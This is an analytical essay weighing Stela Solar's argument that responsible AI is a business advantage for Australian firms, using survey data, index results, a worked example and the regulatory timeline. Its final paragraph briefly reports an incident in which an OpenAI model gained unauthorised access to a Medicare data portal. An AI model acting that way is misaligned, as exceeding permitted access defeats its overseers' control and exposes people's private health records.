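# Stela Solar's argument that responsible AI is a business advantage for Australian firms

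## Who Stela Solar is and what the argument claims

Stela Solar is an Australian technology executive and was the first director of the National AI Centre, which the Australian Government set up in 2021 to help businesses adopt artificial intelligence (AI). In speeches, interviews and articles between 2022 and 2024, Solar argued that firms that use AI responsibly do better business than firms that do not. "Responsible AI" usually means building and using AI so that it is fair, safe, private and explainable, with somebody accountable for what it does. Most people who recommend it do so on moral grounds. Solar's 2023 article for the news site SmartCompany, *How responsible AI can give a competitive advantage to your business*, called it the right thing to do but also "fast becoming a competitive advantage for businesses".

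Solar came to AI through sales. According to Sadler, in *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre*, her first job was in inside sales at a technology start-up. She then worked for technology distributors for some years before spending a decade at Microsoft, three years in Sydney and seven in Seattle. By the end she was the company's global director of AI solution sales and strategy. CSIRO (2021), Australia's national science agency, announced in December 2021 that she would run the new centre from late January 2022.

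The centre moved from CSIRO to the federal industry department on 1 July 2024. Solar left on 15 November that year, as Brandon How reported in *Gig guide*, and soon afterwards joined the consulting firm Accenture as a managing director for data and AI. Stone & Chalk, a network of start-up hubs in Sydney, Melbourne and Adelaide, has since named her chief executive, as the trade site Consultancy.com.au reported on 27 March 2026 in *Stone & Chalk appoints ex-Accenture leader Stela Solar as new CEO*.

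### A centre for raising adoption

The government gave the centre A$53.8 million over four years. Sadler reported that Melissa Price, then science minister, wanted it to "drive early adoption of AI by our businesses" and help small and medium firms overcome barriers. Solar described its tasks as helping firms get started with AI, connecting them with Australian researchers and suppliers, and improving how they use the technology. The centre employed no researchers of its own and worked by talking to companies.

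That largely explains why its director made a business case for ethics. A manager has more reason to start using AI if ethics is presented as a way to get projects approved and win over customers than if it is presented as a separate duty the firm must pay for. The centre's backers also had an interest in adoption. Its two Foundation Partners were CEDA, a membership body for economic policy debate, and Google, which sells AI. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it gave Solar little reason to dwell on the cases that would test it, where responsible practice costs a firm money and brings no return.

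The National AI Centre began with a tour of the country between June and October 2022, when Solar's team held round tables with 135 organisations from industry, universities, government and community groups. The centre's *Listening tour* (2024) lists six messages from these meetings, most of them about ordinary business problems: small firms did not know where to start, skilled people were scarce, and start-ups struggled to win their first Australian customers. The fifth message was about trust. Firms said that their ability to innovate with AI "was also related to" their ability to win the trust of customers and communities. They also said they had heard plenty about principles and wanted tools.

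Solar later worded the message about trust more firmly. In June 2023, in CSIRO's *New report to help business implement responsible AI* (2023), she said that businesses reported their ability to innovate was "directly correlated" with their ability to earn trust. Comments made in meetings are useful evidence of what participants believed, but nobody had measured a correlation. The SmartCompany article also refers to the participants as "135 companies", which makes them sound a little more commercial than they were.

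### The Responsible AI Network

The main product of the tour was the Responsible AI Network, which the centre launched on 16 March 2023. CSIRO (2023) named nine partners:

- three industry associations (the Australian Industry Group, the Australian Information Industry Association and the Tech Council of Australia);
- CEDA;
- Standards Australia;
- The Ethics Centre;
- three research bodies (CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute).

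The network organised its advice under six pillars: law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. CSIRO called the network a world first. When an interviewer pressed her on this, Solar acknowledged that other countries had formed partnerships on responsible AI, but said the Australian one differed because it drew on the whole range of organisations involved.

Solar told Brookes, a reporter for the technology news site InnovationAus, that the network would start with advice and might eventually develop something more structured, such as a voluntary code. Brookes also noted in the article, *AI ethics alliance to put Australian businesses ahead of global curve*, that the network had no consumer or worker groups at its launch, though it was looking for more partners. Ed Husic, by then the industry minister, told Brookes that AI should not be "just a business tool".

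The case for the network rested on public trust, but its partners included no one representing the public. It made sense for a network that existed to advise firms to be made up of firms' representatives and technical experts, and the centre also got outside views from three advisory think tanks, whose 57 members included people from community organisations. But a trade union or consumer body among the partners might have asked for things that an industry association would not, such as a say for staff before an employer brings in AI to assess them.

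The centre did release something close to the voluntary code. According to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre*, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard came out in September 2024, two months before Solar left, and an update called the Guidance for AI Adoption followed in October 2025.

### What "responsible" covered

Solar used the word "responsible" loosely. "Don't get too connected to that word," she told a forum of the Royal Society of New South Wales in November 2023. She said some people call it ethics, and others trustworthiness, safety, or diversity and inclusion, but industry wanted "to do AI well". The published transcript, *Doing AI well* (Solar, 2024), illustrates this with checks that many organisations were not making. She said that more than 74% of organisations worldwide were not checking their data for quality or bias, though she gave no source for that figure, and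 that more than 65% were not checking for drift, the gradual change in data that makes an accurate model less accurate over time.

Bias came up most often. Foyster (2023), in *More About The Bias Within AI From Stela Solar*, quoted Solar on how past data carries gaps and prejudices into a model. The remedies she gave were preparing data and building diverse teams. The other topics were privacy and governance. Solar used "governance" to mean that business leaders, not only the technology department, should decide how a firm uses AI and answer for the results.

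One of Solar's favourite examples was HIVE, a system at Royal Perth Hospital that monitors patients' vital signs remotely and alerts staff when a patient may be getting worse. The health service had set up a community advisory board to help shape it. In BusinessThink's *Ethical AI*, a podcast from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), Solar said the service had linked the board to the system's technical maintenance, so that drift in the data triggered a board meeting. It is a good example because it replaces a vague promise to consult the community with a specific occasion for doing so.

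The loose definition is a problem for the argument. If responsible AI means AI done well, we would expect it to be profitable. A firm that checks whether its model still works will tend to do better than one that never checks, for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics. The interesting version of the thesis is about practices that a purely commercial manager might skip, such as testing for unfairness to a group that brings in little revenue or telling customers that they are talking to a machine. Solar's examples include both these practices and ones that are simply good management.

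### Risks that received little attention

Solar said much less in public about larger dangers from AI. In May 2023 the interviewer for ideaXme's *Stela Solar Leads A "World First in AI"* asked her about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and about "the question of alignment", meaning whether an AI system's goals match those of the people it serves. Solar replied that people had often asked her whether "terminators" would take over the world, and that the new chatbots had improved the conversation by letting the public try the technology and find real uses and problems. She did not address alignment. Asked later about a global charter, she brought up that spring's open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. She said she did not know "how practical or reasonable" a pause was, but she welcomed the letter for drawing attention to responsible AI.

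Solar explained the reasoning behind this on the UNSW podcast at about the same time. She said that narrow AI, which people train to do one specific thing, was "the only thing possible today". She described AI as a tool, not "some being that's just landed on this planet", and said most of its harms were inadvertent. Her motto was "Steer it, don't fear it". A chapter she wrote that year for a public guide to responsible AI was also meant to reassure readers, and described ten uses of AI that the public had already embraced.

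The description of AI as narrow was already open to question. At the Royal Society forum, the chair, Ian Oppermann, said generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request) could do "a broad range of things", according to the transcript in UTS's *How AI working together with human intelligence can enhance scientific discovery* (2023). By 2024, Solar herself was predicting an age of AI agents that would reason and plan alongside people.

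It would be unfair to fault the head of a business adoption centre for not working on catastrophic risk, but the omission limits what the argument can do. Competitive advantage gives a firm a reason to prevent harms for which customers, business partners or regulators will penalise it. Firms need some other reason to prevent harms that fall on strangers, appear years later or cannot be traced to the firm that caused them.

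### The argument in five claims

Solar never set out the argument formally. The SmartCompany article comes closest, and together with the interviews and releases from the same year, it contains five claims.

1. **AI earns money for the firms that use it.** Solar's main evidence was a survey of 200 Australian businesses, published in March 2023, with an average of A$361,000 in extra revenue for each AI project.

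2. **Worries about trust, privacy, security and data quality hold adoption back.** These came from leaders in the same survey. The June 2023 release adds skills to the list of "top blockers", and the listening tour had turned up doubts about cost as well. Better ethics will not supply a missing data scientist, so this claim covers only part of what stands in a firm's way.

3. **Responsible practice removes those worries and prepares firms for coming rules.** Two mechanisms sit together here. One is reassurance: a firm that can show its safeguards has less to fear from a privacy breach or a bad headline. The other is preparation. Solar pointed to the European Union's AI Act and to a "wave" of international standards which, she told Brookes, would catch businesses by surprise. Firms that adapted early would keep their place in supply chains and slower ones might lose theirs. Preparation pays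 only if the rules arrive and bind the firm or its customers.

4. **Responsible firms therefore adopt more AI and take market share from rivals.** In the article, firms that do AI responsibly "will stand out from the competition" because they earn and keep the trust of the communities they serve. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW and the other guest on the podcast, made the same prediction and cited technology companies that already treat customers' privacy with more respect than their competitors do. Solar was delighted by the idea of firms all over the world competing over who could be more ethical. Both were talking mostly about the future.

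5. **Australia is well placed to lead.** No country had yet "worked out" responsible AI, Solar said at the network's launch, and Australia had the ingredients: early AI ethics principles, early investment in research on responsible AI, the world's first online safety regulator and a national attachment to the "fair go". The tour gives this claim weaker support than she suggested. Participants mostly did not know of the ethics principles. The centre observed that most of the tour's hosts had invested in responsible AI researchers, but five of the eight hosts that Solar thanked by name were universities or research institutes.

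The word "advantage" has three meanings in the argument. In the second and third claims, firms need responsible practice to adopt AI at all, because without it projects stall when boards are nervous or customers object. In the fourth claim, the advantage is over rival firms, and in the fifth, it belongs to Australia as a country.

One of these advantages can easily exist without the others. If every Australian firm follows the network's advice, as was hoped, all of them may adopt AI with more confidence and the country may gain on its competitors, but no Australian firm will have gained on another. A firm keeps an edge over its rivals only while they lag, and the centre's job was to stop them lagging. Solar moves between these meanings of advantage without noting the change. The article opens with an advantage "for businesses" and ends by naming the aim as "a competitive advantage for Australia".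 Evidence for one kind of advantage is not evidence for the others. For example, a survey showing that nervous firms put off AI projects has no bearing on whether customers switch to the firm with the better safeguards.

Solar's emphasis also changed over time. At first she spoke mainly about the country and about getting AI into use. In an interview published when CSIRO announced her appointment, she told Trend (2021) that countries with guidelines for AI benefit most from it, because the guidelines become "highways for trusted innovation". A few months later, at an event that Trend (2022) reported on, she said that removing uncertainty and building "trusted pathways" to AI could become "a key differentiator for Australian business". But when the podcast Data Futurology interviewed her that year about Australia's slow adoption, she named three remedies (skills, investment and the growth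 of "tech cities") and did not include responsible practice.

The claim about winning market share dates from 2023, when the network launched and people first rushed to use ChatGPT, and it was less prominent by 2024. In BusinessThink's *Resilience in AI leadership* (2024), Solar told the dean of UNSW's business school that trust, ethics and bias were the "headline news of the moment", that many people were working on them, and that firms had other problems too. She talked about staff who used generative AI without telling their employers, and about how many workers would need retraining. The interview returned to trust at the end, in the sense of whether people could rely on AI systems to get things right. After she left, the centre kept to the older, more modest form of the argument. A slide in a presentation by the National AI Centre (2025) reads "Trust in AI is critical to deployment".

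## What the revenue figures show, and for which firms

Solar's claim that AI earns money for the firms that use it depends on a single survey, which the National AI Centre commissioned and Forrester Consulting conducted in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, so the results describe AI as businesses knew it before generative tools reached most offices. CSIRO published them in March 2023 in *Australia's AI ecosystem momentum*. Decision-makers whose organisations had adopted AI reported that each initiative had brought in an average of A$361,315 in extra revenue and saved 30% of the time that existing processes took.

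### Who answered the survey

Forrester ran two surveys of 100 people each and four interviews, although Solar wrote in the SmartCompany article that "200 Australian businesses were surveyed". The first survey covered IT and business decision-makers with some responsibility for, or influence over, their organisation's AI strategy. The second covered people at organisations that provide AI, including consultancies, industry bodies and academic institutions. Of these organisations, 24% had their headquarters outside Australia.

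Only the first group could report what AI had earned for the firms that bought it, and some of that group had nothing to report yet. Seven per cent worked for organisations that were interested in AI but had no plans to implement it, and another 23% worked for organisations that planned to start within a year. The average is therefore based on at most 70 people. CSIRO (2023) correctly described the respondents in its news release of 14 March as a mixture of decision-makers and AI service providers. Solar's shorter description makes the sample for the revenue figure look almost three times as large as it could have been.

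### What the average leaves out

The A$361,315 average is based on respondents' own estimates. An accurate estimate requires knowing what the firm would have sold without AI, which few firms can work out. *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Bratanova, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2025) cites a Governance Institute of Australia survey in which 93% of respondents said they lacked effective ways to measure the return on AI. CSIRO published no median or range for the gains, so a few big successes could account for much of the average. It also did not state the period the revenue covered.

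The figures are also for revenue, with no costs subtracted. If a firm keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar after paying for the goods and labour needed to supply the extra sales, the average initiative leaves about A$108,000. The firm still has to pay for the AI out of that, which could be expensive, since buyers in the survey used an average of four outside providers per project.

The average also covers only initiatives that firms had implemented. According to research that Bratanova and colleagues cite, an estimated 80% of AI projects never get past the pilot stage. If that rate held for the firms in the survey and the failed pilots earned nothing, the average per project started would be about A$72,000.

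The decision-makers' organisations had a median annual revenue of between A$300 million and A$399 million. A$361,315 is about 0.12% of A$300 million, a gain that an ordinary change in prices or demand would hide. Ten such projects would add 1.2%, enough for a board to notice, but CSIRO did not report how many projects each firm had. When Forrester asked about the benefits of AI, 38% of respondents named revenue growth and 42% named better security.

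*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger study, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Roughly 70% of firms in the four countries had adopted AI, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Yet nine in ten executives reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. These findings do not refute the Forrester figure, because productivity and revenue are different and most executives would probably report a gain of 0.12% as no gain. They do suggest that in 2023 Solar could more safely have called the returns from AI promising than "real".

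Even if the A$361,315 is accurate, it measures the gain from AI, not from responsible AI. Forrester asked buyers what they looked for in an AI provider, but CSIRO published no comparison of earnings between firms with good safeguards and firms without them. Firms that worked with more outside partners did report higher revenue gains, but CSIRO suggested that this might be because they were more mature organisations to begin with. With a selection effect like this, the two groups differ from the start, so the partners may not have caused the gain. Comparing responsible firms with careless ones would raise the same problem, because well-run firms are likely to have both better safeguards and better results.

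### Security, data quality and privacy

The claim that worries hold adoption back comes from the same respondents. New security threats and poor data quality each worried 59% of the decision-makers, and privacy was the other leading concern. CSIRO reported these worries about using AI to analyse customer information, which 58% were already doing. A shortage of people who could build and run AI systems also made adoption harder.

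Solar's article lists the main challenges as "trust, privacy, security and data quality". CSIRO's summary names the last three but not trust. Adding trust moves the findings closer to ethics than the survey did. Bad data and weak security can ruin any IT project, so even a manager with no interest in ethics would want to fix them. Privacy fits Solar's argument better because leaked personal data usually belongs to customers rather than the firm.

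It is also unclear how much these worries limited AI adoption. Seventy per cent of the decision-makers worked for organisations that had already implemented AI, and more of those organisations were expanding its use (24%) than cutting it back (2%). The worries may have slowed projects or made them more expensive without preventing them.

### Small and medium firms

Solar often said that small and medium firms were missing out. In the 2023 interview with ideaXme, she said larger businesses were "twice as likely" to be benefiting from AI, and that 60% to 65% of small and medium firms were asking how to get started. She gave no source for either figure. In the SmartCompany article, she added that the opportunity was "perhaps the largest" for these firms because AI's ability to handle volume and complexity could help them compete with bigger rivals.

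The Forrester survey could not support that last claim. No firm in the decision-maker sample had fewer than 50 employees, and 68% had at least 500. Some of the providers were smaller, but they were selling AI. CSIRO's release still said the study identified barriers that businesses "big and small" face. The revenue figure also makes no sense for a very small business. For a firm with A$2 million in sales, one project would raise sales by 18%, and few firms of that size could hire four providers to carry it out.

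Solar's reasoning about scale is still plausible. A shop with three staff cannot hire a copywriter or a data analyst, and a cheap AI tool can do some of the work of both. But Solar was predicting what small firms could gain, and so far they have been slower than larger firms to adopt AI.

The official figures in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* go further than Solar did on that gap. The bureau surveyed nearly 7,000 businesses and found that about 35% of large ones had used AI in that financial year, compared with 22% of medium-sized ones and about 11% of small and micro businesses. Large firms were about three times as likely as small ones to use AI, though using it does not necessarily mean benefiting from it.

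The National AI Centre's tracking survey gives much higher adoption figures for smaller firms. The research firm Fifth Quadrant has collected 400 responses a month since May 2024 from businesses with up to 500 staff (National AI Centre, *How we collect data on AI adoption*). Saadeldin (2026), in *AI adoption insights*, put adoption at 43% for December 2025 to February 2026, down from 45% in the previous quarter.

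Timing explains little of the difference between 11% and 43%, because the tracker already showed 37% in December 2024. The two surveys probably reach different firms and count different things. Fifth Quadrant finds respondents through research panels, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than most business owners. It also defines AI broadly, as technology that lets machines "simulate intelligent behaviour".

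Most of this use is shallow. iStart's *SMEs believe in AI, but don’t trust themselves to use it* reports that only 8% of small and medium firms used AI broadly across the business. Dynamic Business' *Why most small businesses using AI still aren’t seeing productivity gains* reported in September 2026 that the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia, a lobby group, had found that 14% of small businesses had integrated AI meaningfully.

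Evidence on what small firms have gained is thin. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' earlier announcement, *Australian AI Adoption Tracker report shows business harnessing AI*, said that 22% of businesses were seeing faster decisions and 18% better productivity. But the tracker's published questionnaire asks whether AI "can help" a business achieve these outcomes, so the figures may reflect hopes as much as results. According to the National AI Centre's *Building AI capability through collaboration*, National Australia Bank (NAB) found that one in five of the small and medium firms using AI reported transformational improvements. This figure is also self-reported, and it excludes firms that have not tried AI.

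### Distrust, or no reason to start

The tracker seems at first to support what Solar said about trust. Among firms with no plans to adopt AI, about 65% distrusted its decisions or strongly preferred to keep human control, which Saadeldin calls the dominant barrier. In the same group, 54% said AI was not relevant to their business. Cost and skills were cited far less often, at 20%.

Those percentages leave out an important group. In the same quarter, 19% of all small and medium firms said they did not know how to use AI in their business. The questionnaire treats this as a separate answer from having no plans to adopt. Once we take away that 19% and the 43% that had adopted AI, at most 38% of firms remain. The reasons, as shares of all small and medium firms, then work out roughly as follows:

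| Reason for not using AI | Share of all small and medium firms |
|---|---|
| Distrust of AI, or a preference for human control | up to 25% |
| AI not relevant to the business | up to 21% |
| Does not know how to use AI | 19% |

Distrust is the most common single reason, but lack of relevance and lack of know-how together account for up to 40% of firms. Firms could give more than one reason, so the first two rows overlap. A firm that sees no use for AI also has little incentive to overcome its distrust. Fewer than 30% of firms in construction and agriculture, where many owners see no use for AI, have adopted it, compared with more than half in services and in health and education.

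The 65% also combines two attitudes that call for different responses. Seeing AI tested might persuade an owner who fears it will make bad decisions, but a builder who prefers to price jobs in person may not want AI to do it even after thorough testing. Saadeldin argues that businesses need to know what safeguards exist before they will invest, which is close to Solar's view, but the tracker does not measure whether safeguards would change anyone's mind. When NAB asked small and medium firms what would give them more confidence to use AI, they mostly wanted practical examples from businesses like their own and proof that AI was relevant and worth the money, according to NAB's *Beyond the hype*.

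The behaviour of firms that already use AI also poses a problem for Solar's argument. Their most common safeguard is checking AI's output before it affects customers, and only about half of them do it. Fewer tell customers about AI or give them a way to complain. Many small firms have therefore adopted AI without first putting responsible practices in place. Firms that haven't adopted AI may be more cautious and need such practices before they start, but good safeguards cannot have been a general condition of adoption for the 43% that already use it.

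### Research, patents and a count of companies

Solar also wanted Australia as a country to profit from AI, and here she drew on a second study. *Australia’s artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Hajkowicz, Bratanova and colleagues, 2023) found that Australia produced 1.6% of the world's AI research in the first half of 2023 but only 0.24% of AI patent applications. CSIRO (2023) rounded the patent figure to 0.2% in its December release, where Solar said that Australia had "the leading players on the court" but still had to work out how to score with them.

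The gap in AI patents is real, but Australian inventors had about the same share of patents on all subjects. Patents are also a rough guide to innovation. Hajkowicz and colleagues cite research in which only 36% of new products led to a patent application. Their 28 interviewees blamed a small market, scarce talent and a low appetite for risk, and more responsible AI would not obviously fix any of these. The interviewees did think the trusted "Australian brand" gave the country an opening in safe and responsible AI, but Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had the same ambition. Some Australian businesses thought it might be a mistake to aim for global leadership in AI at all.

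The same study counted 544 Australian AI companies. The 2025 update by Bratanova and colleagues counted 1,533, which the trade publication IDM's *Melbourne Beats Sydney as Australia's AI Capital* reported as "nearly tripling", while acknowledging that better data explained part of the rise. Bratanova and colleagues warn that the two counts are not directly comparable, and most of the rise probably comes from the change of method. The 2023 count included only companies whose main business was making and selling AI. The 2025 count added companies that adopt AI, searched for 337 keywords instead of 105, and also looked at job advertisements. Listed companies went from 13 to 412, which accounts for 40% of the increase, and most of those are adopters such as miners and energy firms. Only 110 of the private companies were founded in 2023 or 2024.

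They also report that Australia received A$0.7 billion in private AI investment in 2024, last in a list of the top 20 countries. The 2023 study, using figures from the same Stanford University index, ranked Australia 11th for 2022, with A$1.9 billion. Over roughly the same period, Australia ranked tenth in the Global Index on Responsible AI, so a good record on responsibility had not been enough to sustain investment.

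## Whether responsible practice wins trust and customers

Solar argues in SmartCompany that a firm that uses AI responsibly gains three advantages over its rivals: customers' trust, fewer damaging news stories, and readiness for new standards and laws. Responsible practice wins trust only if customers notice it. Avoiding scandals is an advantage only if they are likely or damaging enough, and preparing for rules helps only if the rules take effect.

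Solar's example of a scandal came from medicine, where gaps in data on women's health had led doctors to misdiagnose heart attacks. In June 2023 she warned that AI developed without proper checks could "significantly damage company reputation and customer loyalty", as iTnews reported in *Many Australian businesses stuck in building responsible AI programs*. In the same statement, she made the untested claim that innovation and trust were "directly correlated".

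Toby Walsh made the commercial claim most plainly. "Responsibility can actually be seen as a business advantage," he said on BusinessThink's podcast, predicting that customers would increasingly start "voting with their feet". His only evidence was privacy-minded technology companies, which he did not name. Solar welcomed competition over responsible AI because she expected it to produce better "ways, methods and frameworks" for it. That is a good reason for the public to want firms to compete this way, but it does not show that a firm would profit from doing so.

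Solar also thought that leaders who used AI "the right way" were already experiencing the advantage, according to UNSW Business School's notes to another podcast episode. The school gave the example of Dimitry Tran, who owns three healthcare businesses that run on AI. Tran's success may be due as much to a useful product as to careful use of AI.

### What buyers say and what they check

Forrester's November 2022 survey offers some support for the claim about customers. Forrester asked what organisations look for in an AI provider, and CSIRO published the results for 16 criteria. Adherence to responsible and trustworthy AI practices was important or very important to 53% of respondents, compared with 51% for a clear return on investment and 46% for flexible prices. The top two criteria were the ability to handle a whole project (59%) and knowledge of legal and privacy requirements (57%).

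The ranking means little, because all 16 criteria scored between 45% and 59%. If the answers came from the 100 decision-makers, as seems likely, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Only 17% called responsible practice very important, but buyers rated it about as highly as ordinary commercial qualities such as fast customer support. Decision-makers also named AI governance as one of the three hardest capabilities to source, and only 18% of service providers offered advice on AI ethics. A supplier with those skills could probably have found customers.

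Few buyers check their suppliers, which takes more work than calling something important in a survey. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) found that about two-thirds of organisations used AI from outside vendors, but only 21% had assessed a vendor's performance claims for models they could not see inside. Even if all of that 21% were vendors' customers, fewer than a third of such customers had checked.

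The public also says it wants assurance. A National AI Centre slide cites a KPMG finding that 83% of Australians would be more willing to trust AI systems if safeguards were in place, such as adherence to international standards and monitoring for accuracy. But people who trust a firm more may still buy from a cheaper competitor. To learn how much assurance is worth to customers, researchers would have to offer people the same service with and without it, at different prices, and see what they buy.

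A firm could even lose customers by being open about its use of AI. According to the same slide, Australians are among the least accepting and least optimistic people in the world about AI. Some may leave the firm for a rival that uses AI without saying so, even if the first firm has much better safeguards.

### How the Responsible AI Index keeps score

The Responsible AI Index is the main Australian attempt to measure responsible practice. Fifth Quadrant released editions in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two latest surveyed people who make decisions about AI in organisations that have at least 20 employees and use AI or are introducing it.

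Its best-known finding is a gap between belief and practice. In 2023 iTnews reported that 82% of businesses believed they were practising AI responsibly, while fewer than 24% had measures in place to ensure this. For 2024 the figures were 78% and 29%. Ed Husic announced the 2024 figures in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*, which describes this belief as correct "in only 29 per cent of cases".

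Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) compares two averages across 413 respondents: 78% agreement with eight statements about the organisation's AI, and 29% take-up of example practices. Fifth Quadrant did not check whether any particular firm's beliefs were correct, and some of the pairings are loose. It set the 84% who said their AI complied with privacy and security regulations against the 31% who had reported security vulnerabilities, so a compliant firm with no vulnerabilities to report would add to the gap. The gap in another pairing is harder to excuse. While 73% said people could challenge their AI in good time, only 30% had set up a way to put things right for members of the public whom it harmed.

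The 2025 edition surveyed 418 decision-makers about 45 practices. The average score was 43 out of 100, down from 44 the year before. Twelve per cent of organisations scored at least 70, which Fifth Quadrant calls "Leading". An organisation earns two points for each practice it has implemented and one for each it plans to implement. A firm that planned to implement all 45 practices but had implemented none would therefore score 50, enough for the second-highest group, "Implementing".

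Fifth Quadrant has since let organisations score themselves online. Nearly 250 did, averaging 44, which the company's article *Most Australian AI has no safety net* calls a fair reading of the national picture. This average matches the survey's, but the online scores were more spread out, with 31% of organisations in the lowest band and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the survey. Organisations that chose to take the test may also differ from those that did not. Only 20% had robust processes to detect problems such as drift once a system was in use, one of the checks Solar had urged in 2023.

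### Whether the leaders do better

In its 2025 executive summary, Fifth Quadrant claims that Leading organisations with AI standards achieve benefits "at nearly triple the rate" of the lowest group, Emerging, and takes this as proof that standards produce "superior business results". The full results are more mixed. The first three rows below show the share of organisations that reported a benefit from AI standards or guidelines, and the last three show the share that said AI itself had fully achieved an outcome.

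| Reported result | Emerging | Developing | Implementing | Leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards: efficiency and lower risk | 26% | 49% | 57% | 84% |
| Standards: innovation and competitive advantage | 23% | 34% | 57% | 82% |
| Standards: customer trust and satisfaction | 28% | 32% | 51% | 62% |
| AI: better customer experience | 16% | 22% | 31% | 60% |
| AI: productivity | 25% | 25% | 35% | 47% |
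| AI: revenue, profit or cash flow | 25% | 16% | 27% | 33% |

The Index's figures on financial success are weak evidence that responsible AI is good for business. The share of organisations reporting financial success was only eight percentage points higher among Leading organisations than among Emerging ones, and with groups of 50 and 70 organisations, the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points. Developing organisations had adopted more than twice as many responsible practices as Emerging ones but reported financial success less often.

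The gap in customer experience is too large to be due to chance, but respondents were reporting what AI had achieved, not what responsible AI had achieved. Leading organisations also used between five and six kinds of AI technology on average, against fewer than two in the Emerging group, and 42% had at least four years' experience with AI, against 12%. Nearly half of the Leading organisations had 1,000 or more employees. We would expect organisations like these to get more out of AI even if their safeguards made no difference.

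The questions about standards test Solar's claim more directly, and the leaders are well ahead on them. But the same person reported both the practices and the benefits, so an optimistic manager could inflate both figures. Someone who had spent two years introducing a standard would also be reluctant to say it had no benefit. Only 40% of all the organisations with standards reported customer trust, the mechanism Solar emphasised most, as a benefit, compared with 52% that reported efficiency and lower risk.

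The claims became stronger as other people repeated them. A trade notice, *RESPONSIBLE AI INDEX 2025 RELEASED* (2025), says leaders achieve "up to three times greater" benefits, although the survey measured how many organisations reported a benefit, not how large it was. The notice also credits responsible AI with productivity gains at 30% of organisations, although the survey question was about AI in general. The government's business advice page, *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, tells smaller organisations that "even small steps" can lead to greater productivity. But the share of organisations reporting full success on productivity was 25% at both the Emerging level and the next level, Developing.

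The National AI Centre sponsors the Index, and Fifth Quadrant offers services in responsible AI, so both benefit from a finding that responsible AI is good for business. They deserve credit for publishing the detailed results, including the weak one on revenue, but their enthusiastic summary reflects their interest in the outcome.

Fifth Quadrant also asked directly about competitive advantage. In response, 31% of respondents said a responsible approach gave a significant advantage over competitors, up from 27% in 2024, and another 52% said it gave a slight one. These answers record what managers believe, and two rivals who each believe their responsible AI puts them ahead of the other cannot both be right.

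### Two firms and a certificate

An invented example shows when responsible practice gives a firm an edge. Firms A and B sell the same AI service. Each has 1,000 customers, and each customer brings in A$100 of profit a year. Firm A then starts spending A$10,000 a year on testing its system and handling complaints.

If customers cannot see the difference, none of them switch and Firm A is A$10,000 worse off. To make the difference visible, Firm A pays an outside auditor A$2,000 a year for a certificate, which persuades 150 of Firm B's customers to switch. Firm B then buys the same safeguards and certificate and wins its customers back.

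| Situation | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm spends on safeguards | A$100,000 | A$100,000 |
| Firm A spends, and customers cannot tell | A$90,000 | A$100,000 |
| Firm A has a certificate, and 150 customers switch | A$103,000 | A$85,000 |
| Both firms have certificates | A$88,000 | A$88,000 |
| Both have certificates, and each gains 150 new customers | A$103,000 | A$103,000 |

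Firm B should copy Firm A, because it then earns A$88,000 instead of A$85,000. Firm A cannot then stop without losing 150 customers in turn. Both firms end up earning less than when neither followed responsible practice, although their customers get a safer service. This is the competition Solar hoped for, and it benefits the public as she wanted, but it gives neither firm an advantage.

The best defence of her argument is that trust can enlarge the whole market. If certificates bring in people who had avoided AI services, each firm needs only 120 new customers to be back where it started, and any more are a gain. That fits her claims about adoption and the country better than her claim about market share. A firm that moves first also keeps its extra profit until its rivals catch up, which may take years. Organisations with at least four years' experience of AI averaged 54 on the Index, compared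 with 42 for newer users.

A certificate helps a firm win trust only if it is good evidence of responsible practice. In the 2025 Index, 36% of organisations said they had in place ISO/IEC 42001, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for managing AI. So did 20% of the Emerging group, who on average had implemented only four or five of the 45 practices. Customers would learn little from a firm's own claim to follow the standard, but they would learn more from an independent audit if auditors sometimes fail firms.

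Safeguards can also pay for themselves even if customers never hear of them. Suppose Firm A would lose A$200,000 in a serious failure, and its testing cuts the yearly chance of one from 10% to 5%. The testing then saves an average of A$10,000 a year, exactly what it costs. This makes avoiding scandal the most dependable part of Solar's case for a single firm. However, this reasoning applies only to harms that also hurt the firm, and managers do not seem very worried about those. Damage to reputation was their top concern about using AI in 2025, but only 14% were very concerned about it.

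### The rules that came

Solar was right that rules were coming, but most Australian firms had longer to prepare than her article suggested. The ISO standard came out in 2023. The EU AI Act, which affects Australian firms that sell AI products in Europe, became law in 2024, and its duties start in stages. In Australia, Husic released a proposal for mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings on the same day as the Voluntary AI Safety Standard.

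The government did not turn that proposal into a general AI law. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the National AI Plan of December 2025 favoured voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws. By then the Guidance for AI Adoption had replaced the voluntary standard's ten guardrails with six practices. Firms that had organised their work around the guardrails had to reorganise some of it, though testing and record-keeping are useful under either scheme.

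Policy changed again in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with legislation due in early 2027. On 10 November he promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, following a review of a June incident in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a Medicare data portal. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that companies developing the most advanced AI will have to allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the government quickly of incidents. The rules will cover all such companies operating in Australia, including those that had nothing to do with the breach, so one company's failure can create costs for more careful competitors.

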